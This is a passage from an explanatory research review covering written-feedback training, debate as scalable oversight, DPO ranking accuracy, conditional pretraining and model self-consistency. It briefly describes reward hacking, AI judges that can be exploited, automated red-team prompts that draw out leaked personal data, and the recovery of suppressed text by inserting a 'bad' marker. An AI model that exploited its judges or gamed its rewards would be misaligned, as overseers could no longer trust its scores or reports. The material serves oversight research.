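Chen and colleagues also call ILF's training signal "process-based" in their conclusion. Process-based training rewards good steps instead of good results, in the hope of discouraging reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The description fits the criticism, which explains how to change the program, but not the selection of training data, because unit tests check only the final program. A refinement that passed the three tests would qualify even if it ignored the criticism or failed on other inputs. The summarization study comes closer, since it selects refinements for their use of the feedback, but the selected refinement dealt with the most important point only 57.4% of the time.

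### Written feedback in later training methods

By 2026, researchers were combining written feedback with reinforcement learning. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers a question, receives a critique and answers again. Training then makes the model more likely to give a good second answer on its first attempt. ILF has the same aim but imitates one selected refinement, while the newer method weights each revision by its quality. Because the same model writes both answers, the newer method can also calculate how probable each revision was. ILF had to assume that this probability was constant. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also makes the model its own teacher.

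Chen and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the gap between human and model-written feedback would narrow. It has probably closed for beginner programming tasks, since current models can solve most of them unaided. Developers now often train on judgements from AI as well as from people, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that AI judgements can be brittle or exploitable. The risk is greatest where no test can confirm that a criticism is right.

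A score can replace written feedback when performance is easy to measure. In *EvoPrompting*, Chen and two co-authors had a language model write code for new neural networks. They trained each network and scored it on accuracy and size. They then used the best designs as examples in the next prompt and to tune the language model. The resulting designs were about the same size as the best earlier ones and beat them on 21 of 30 tasks in a benchmark that tests how well networks imitate classic algorithms such as sorting.

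### Whether people can judge well enough

ILF depends on people who can see what is wrong with an output. This was fairly easy in the two studies, because the programs came with failed tests and the Reddit posts were short. Even so, two annotators comparing the same pair of summaries agreed only 70% of the time.

Chen helped build *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test that makes judgement harder by asking multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The question writers had read the whole passage. Other people working under a tight time limit could answer only half of the questions, so skimming often wasn't enough. Careful human readers scored 93.5%, while the models of the time reached 55.4%. Models have improved greatly since then, but long passages are still useful for studying scalable oversight because a person who hasn't read the passage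 can play the supervisor who knows less than the AI, while the researchers know the right answer.

One proposal for helping such a supervisor is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. A judge might spot a false argument more easily if an opponent exposes it. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), with Chen as fourth author, tested a simple version with people in every role in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Writers who knew the passage wrote one convincing argument for the correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Judges who had not read the full passage then chose between the two answers. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, although excerpts that people had selected from the passage did.

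The lack of any rebuttal was an obvious possible explanation for the earlier result. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that Chen did not co-author, added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

Later studies are more favourable to debate, partly because many of them use a different baseline, consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. This could mean that debate helps, or only that a persuasive adviser arguing for the wrong answer does harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger consultants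 made judges less accurate.

Recording the judges' opinions beforehand helps separate the two explanations. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain from debate for human judges, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and no improvement from consultancy. Its claim that the benefit carries over to related topics is unconvincing, because the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and is therefore consistent with chance.

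So debate can help people, but neither experiment repeats the NYU reading task. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) returns to reading comprehension, but with language models as both debaters and judges. The judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, even when each debater had only one turn and could not answer the other. Arguments from models trained as lone consultants were less useful, even when the judge saw two of them side by side in the same format. The single turn may therefore not have been the main problem at NYU. Practising against an opponent may teach debaters to write arguments that are more useful to a judge.

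Debate could also provide the reward for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* applies it to cases where a weaker judge scores a stronger model's answers. The paper cites a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games. For a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, debate had the highest success rate of the four, but success declined in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

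## Whether models learn preferences and answer consistently

Criticism and debate can improve people's judgements, but those judgements only matter if the model learns them in training. When the judgement is a choice between two responses, researchers can test this by checking whether the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran this test on open models from several developers. Most of the models ranked fewer than 60% of the pairs correctly on common datasets. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs, rarely corrected the ones that a model ranked incorrectly at the start.

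### What the DPO loss measures

The share of pairs that a model orders correctly is its ranking accuracy. A pair counts as correct if the preferred response is at least as probable as the rejected one. DPO might seem certain to raise this figure, but its loss measures something slightly different. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

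Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction is a response's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model, which is the model at the start of training. The loss falls whenever the preferred response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, even if it is still much lower.

At the first step the model and the reference model are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693, for every pair, whether the model ranks it correctly or not. Now suppose that the reference model gives the rejected response a probability of $p_l$ and the preferred one a lower probability, $p_w$. On a logarithmic scale, the rejected response's initial lead is

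$$c = \log \frac{p_l}{p_w}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. This is because the ranking changes where the two responses are equally probable, and there the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\beta c$. The table gives this threshold for $\beta = 0.1$.

| $c$ | Initial lead of the rejected response | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Agreement needed among raters |
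|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times as probable | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.313 | 73% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ times | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Suppose $c$ is 10, so the rejected response starts out 22,000 times as likely as the preferred one, and training reduces this to 20 times. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.40, but the model still ranks the rejected response higher. Gaps as large as the initial one arise easily because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the preferred response is 30 tokens longer and each extra token has a probability of 70%, those tokens alone bring $c$ above 10. The pairs that were hardest to correct were indeed much longer than the easy ones.

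The last column of the table follows from a second result, about perfect training. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of $y_w$ by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With 75% support and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. That is enough to reverse odds of 22,000 to 1 against $y_w$, but far too little when $c$ is 50. The same formula holds for RLHF, so even perfect training with either method leaves some pairs in the wrong order.

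### Results on finished models and during training

Actual models fall far short of this ideal. The next table gives results on AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. The ideal depends on $\beta$, so the table shows its median over a range of $\beta$ values. The developers trained the first two models with DPO and the other two with RLHF.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, normalised for length | Ideal, normalised for length |
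|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

A model can score 40% without having learned the preferences backwards, because people usually prefer the longer response and every extra token makes a response less probable. Averaging over tokens removes this effect, but the models then do little better than chance. The gap between the actual and ideal figures probably exaggerates how badly training went, since the ideal assumes training on these same pairs and there is no evidence that the four models had seen them.

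The training experiments avoid this problem by testing models on their own training data. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, with three seeds each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the models widened the margin on pairs they already ranked correctly. When the held-out loss was lowest, where a developer would normally stop, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked incorrectly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the models were overfitting.

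All these runs used one dataset, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot responses. The theorem applies to any dataset, but how often $c$ is large depends on the data and the reference model. The evidence for RLHF is even weaker because the experiments include only finished models and no RLHF training runs.

### Whether ranking accuracy matters

Nobody uses a chatbot to rank a fixed list of responses, so if a model's own responses improve, it may not matter that it still gives a high probability to some rejected text it would almost never produce. Chen and colleagues largely accept this point. They do not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they note that a model could rank perfectly and write badly. They use ranking accuracy to examine what training does, partly because many preference methods were designed to improve it.

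Chen and her colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, using GPT-4 to judge Pythia's responses to 500 prompts. Early in training, the two rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. The same pattern appeared when they varied the influence of the reference model in the loss. They suspect that widening the margins between preferred and rejected responses too far damages the general writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining.

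Zhang and Ranganath, who co-wrote the paper, later made a more formal case for win rate in *Preference learning made easy* (2025). They require any measure based on preference data to favour responses that people prefer and to weight each response by how often the model produces it. They prove that only win rate and close variants of it meet both requirements. Ranking accuracy and DPO's loss on a fixed dataset fail the second. A model can get better at ordering two responses in the dataset while becoming more likely to write a third, worse one that is not in it.

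Methods that optimise win rate directly still aren't necessarily the best choice in practice. In experiments, Zhang and Ranganath found that RLHF did much worse than theory predicted, even with a perfect judge in place of the learned reward model. Win rate correlated more strongly with how well a run had minimised its loss than with the choice of objective. They advise DPO users to select checkpoints by win rate, since the loss can be misleading.

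There is also direct evidence that correcting a model's wrong rankings may not be worthwhile. DPO gives the most weight to pairs in which the preferred response has become less likely relative to the rejected one during training. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced the weight of these pairs. Llama 3 8B trained this way had a length-corrected win rate of 54.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.2% for DPO. Increasing the weight of these pairs gave worse results than DPO. The gains on other tests were only one or two points, and some of the pairs given less weight may have been mislabelled, but the result fits the view that a model can write better without correcting its rankings.

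### What later research found about DPO

The objection is less reassuring when DPO's loss improves but the responses do not. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines DPO's target as how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's, compared with the reference model. A model can score perfectly on this measure while both responses become less probable, in which case the lost probability goes to other text, good or bad.

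Several studies have observed such losses. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) describes DPO runs in which the scores of rejected responses fell drastically while those of preferred responses stopped rising. This matters more in mathematics than in conversation, because making one wrong answer less likely does not make the right one more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses ratings of how much better one response is than another, and the resulting models had higher win rates than models trained on rankings alone.

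Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, reach a condition very close to Chen's. If the reference model favours a rejected response strongly enough, the optimal model favours it too. DPO's adjustments also weaken as the model's preference for the rejected response shrinks. For a pair with $c = 50$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the adjustment at the point where the ranking would change is about 1% of its initial strength. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives. This is hard to reconcile with Chen's formula, which gives both methods the same optimum, and they concede that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected response in these cases. They propose adding an explicit constraint that the model must rank the preferred response higher.

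DPO can also fail without a bad starting point, because the choice of comparisons can affect the outcome. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a toy model with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0 points. The model has a single adjustable number, so it can make the first response more probable only by making the second, which is the best, less probable. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third responses, DPO gave the best response a probability of 21%, the lowest of the three. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best response got 48%. A real language model is far more flexible than this toy model.

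DPO assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores determines what share of people prefer one to the other. Under this assumption, if 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, then about 78% must prefer A to C. Wills and colleagues prove that when real preferences don't fit the assumption, some error remains however large the model is.

When people disagree, DPO can fail to favour the responses with the highest average value. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the example of three equally large groups of readers. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly favours medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but DPO favours the medium ones because it takes into account how often people prefer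 a response but not how strongly.

By 2025, DPO was the most widely used method that skips the reward model, according to Shirali and colleagues, but typical practice had moved away from a fixed set of human choices. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 labelled one dataset and a reward model labelled the other, which consisted of Llama 3's own responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and that the rejected ones matter less. Many researchers also repeat the process with fresh responses, which helped considerably in the Meta experiments. Chen's theorem suggests one reason. If each round starts from an updated reference model, progress in one round reduces $c$ for the next. Leading developers publish too little about their methods to show how much of this they have adopted.

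Chen and colleagues also raise two safety concerns. The first is that errors could feed back into training if models with poor ranking accuracy judge other models or generate their own training signal. But poor ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model a poor judge, since a judge usually reads both responses and states a verdict rather than assigning each one a probability. The second concern, which the experiments support better, is that the loss can keep improving while the model's responses get worse, so developers need better ways to tell whether preference training has worked.

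### Building preferences into pretraining

Preference training begins with a model that has already learned to imitate internet text, including insults and leaked phone numbers. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it is better to use human preferences to guide the model from the start of training. Chen was the third author, and her homepage lists the paper as an oral presentation at ICML, a machine learning conference.

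They trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following the standard style guide for Python code. Automatic tools scored every sentence or line, so "human preferences" here means the output of a classifier or a rule checker. They compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives:

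- Filtering drops documents with low scores.
- Conditional training labels each sentence or line as good or bad.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of tokens in bad passages.
- Reward-weighted regression gives passages with higher scores more weight in the loss.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts the score that the model expected.

Conditional training worked best overall. It puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, and the model learns to predict text that fits the marker. Users then start every request with the "good" marker. The model still learns facts and grammar from the bad passages, which filtering would discard. On two of the three tasks, filtering reduced general ability the most.

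With ordinary pretraining, the model's text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. Conditional training reduced it to 0.0011. In the test for personal information, a model trained conditionally from the start produced 0.0013 detected items per character. The rate was 0.0018 when conditional training began halfway through the data, after ordinary pretraining, and 0.0023 when it began with only a tenth left. Developers usually use far less than a tenth of the data for fine-tuning, so the comparison gave the later start an advantage.

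The advantage also held when another language model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. After ten rounds of attack, the model with conditional pretraining leaked about as much personal information as the fine-tuned one did after one round. But the attacks kept getting more effective, and no method produced a model that resisted them. Conditional pretraining also matched ordinary pretraining on language tests but was worse at writing code. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but dropped it because their results were poor, so the comparison leaves out RLHF and shows an advantage only over supervised fine-tuning.

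Google soon applied the idea to a much larger model, PaLM 2, and got good results on toxicity after marking only a fraction of the training data. The more recent work on biological hazards described earlier used filtering instead. A model with conditional training has still learned from the bad text, and someone who can insert the "bad" marker may be able to recover it. That may be acceptable for rude comments, but not when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

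### Whether a model's answers agree with each other

A model that writes what people prefer can still contradict itself. In *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) defined two kinds of consistency and tested OpenAI's models of the time for both.

Hypothetical consistency means that a model can correctly say what it would answer to another prompt. Suppose a model continues "The train was late, so we" with "took a taxi". When asked how it would continue those words, it should pick "took a taxi" from a list. In the experiment, the list had five options: the model's own continuation, those of three other models and the original text. Random guessing would therefore be right 20% of the time. The prompts came from 400 recent Wikipedia articles and 400 everyday conversations.

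Compositional consistency means that a model's final answer stays the same when one step of a problem is replaced with the model's own answer to that step. If a model answers 6 to 2 × 3, it should give the same result for (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) as for 6 + (6 / 2). Chen and colleagues tested this on 400 arithmetic expressions and on 400 questions about American geography, which the models had to translate into a formal query language. To count as consistent, a model also had to get the intermediate step right.

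| Test | GPT-3 (davinci-003) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, Wikipedia | 26–31% | 18–27% |
| Hypothetical, conversations | 30–37% | up to 60% |
| Compositional, arithmetic | under 50% | under 50% |
| Compositional, geography | under 65% | under 65% |

Three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance on the hypothetical test. GPT-4's 60% is hard to interpret because the other options included continuations from those three weaker models, so GPT-4 could have scored well by choosing the best-written option without recognising its own. On the other hand, the test accepted only the letter of the right option and gave no credit for an equivalent phrase.

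The arithmetic result partly reflects inaccuracy. The expressions used numbers up to 999 with several layers of brackets, and more accurate models were also more consistent. But in 90% of the inconsistent cases, the model got the intermediate step right in isolation and still gave two different final answers to the whole problem.

These rates no longer describe current models, which are far better at arithmetic, but the problem did not disappear with GPT-4. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports contradictions in later models' answers to simple problems. It cites Chen's two categories as earlier work but uses its own measures of inconsistency, and it proposes automatic ways to repair the contradictions. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Chen's tests on the models of 2026.

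Chen and colleagues conclude only that people should be wary of trusting models on complex tasks without testing them, but their definitions are also relevant to what a model reports about itself. If a safety tester asks a model whether it would help forge an invoice, the reply is a prediction of the kind the hypothetical test examines, and it is useful only if it matches what the model does when someone actually makes the request. Similarly, checking every step of a written explanation is of limited use if the model would reach a different answer from the same steps. A tester can check for either problem by giving the model the real request, or its own intermediate results, and comparing the answers.
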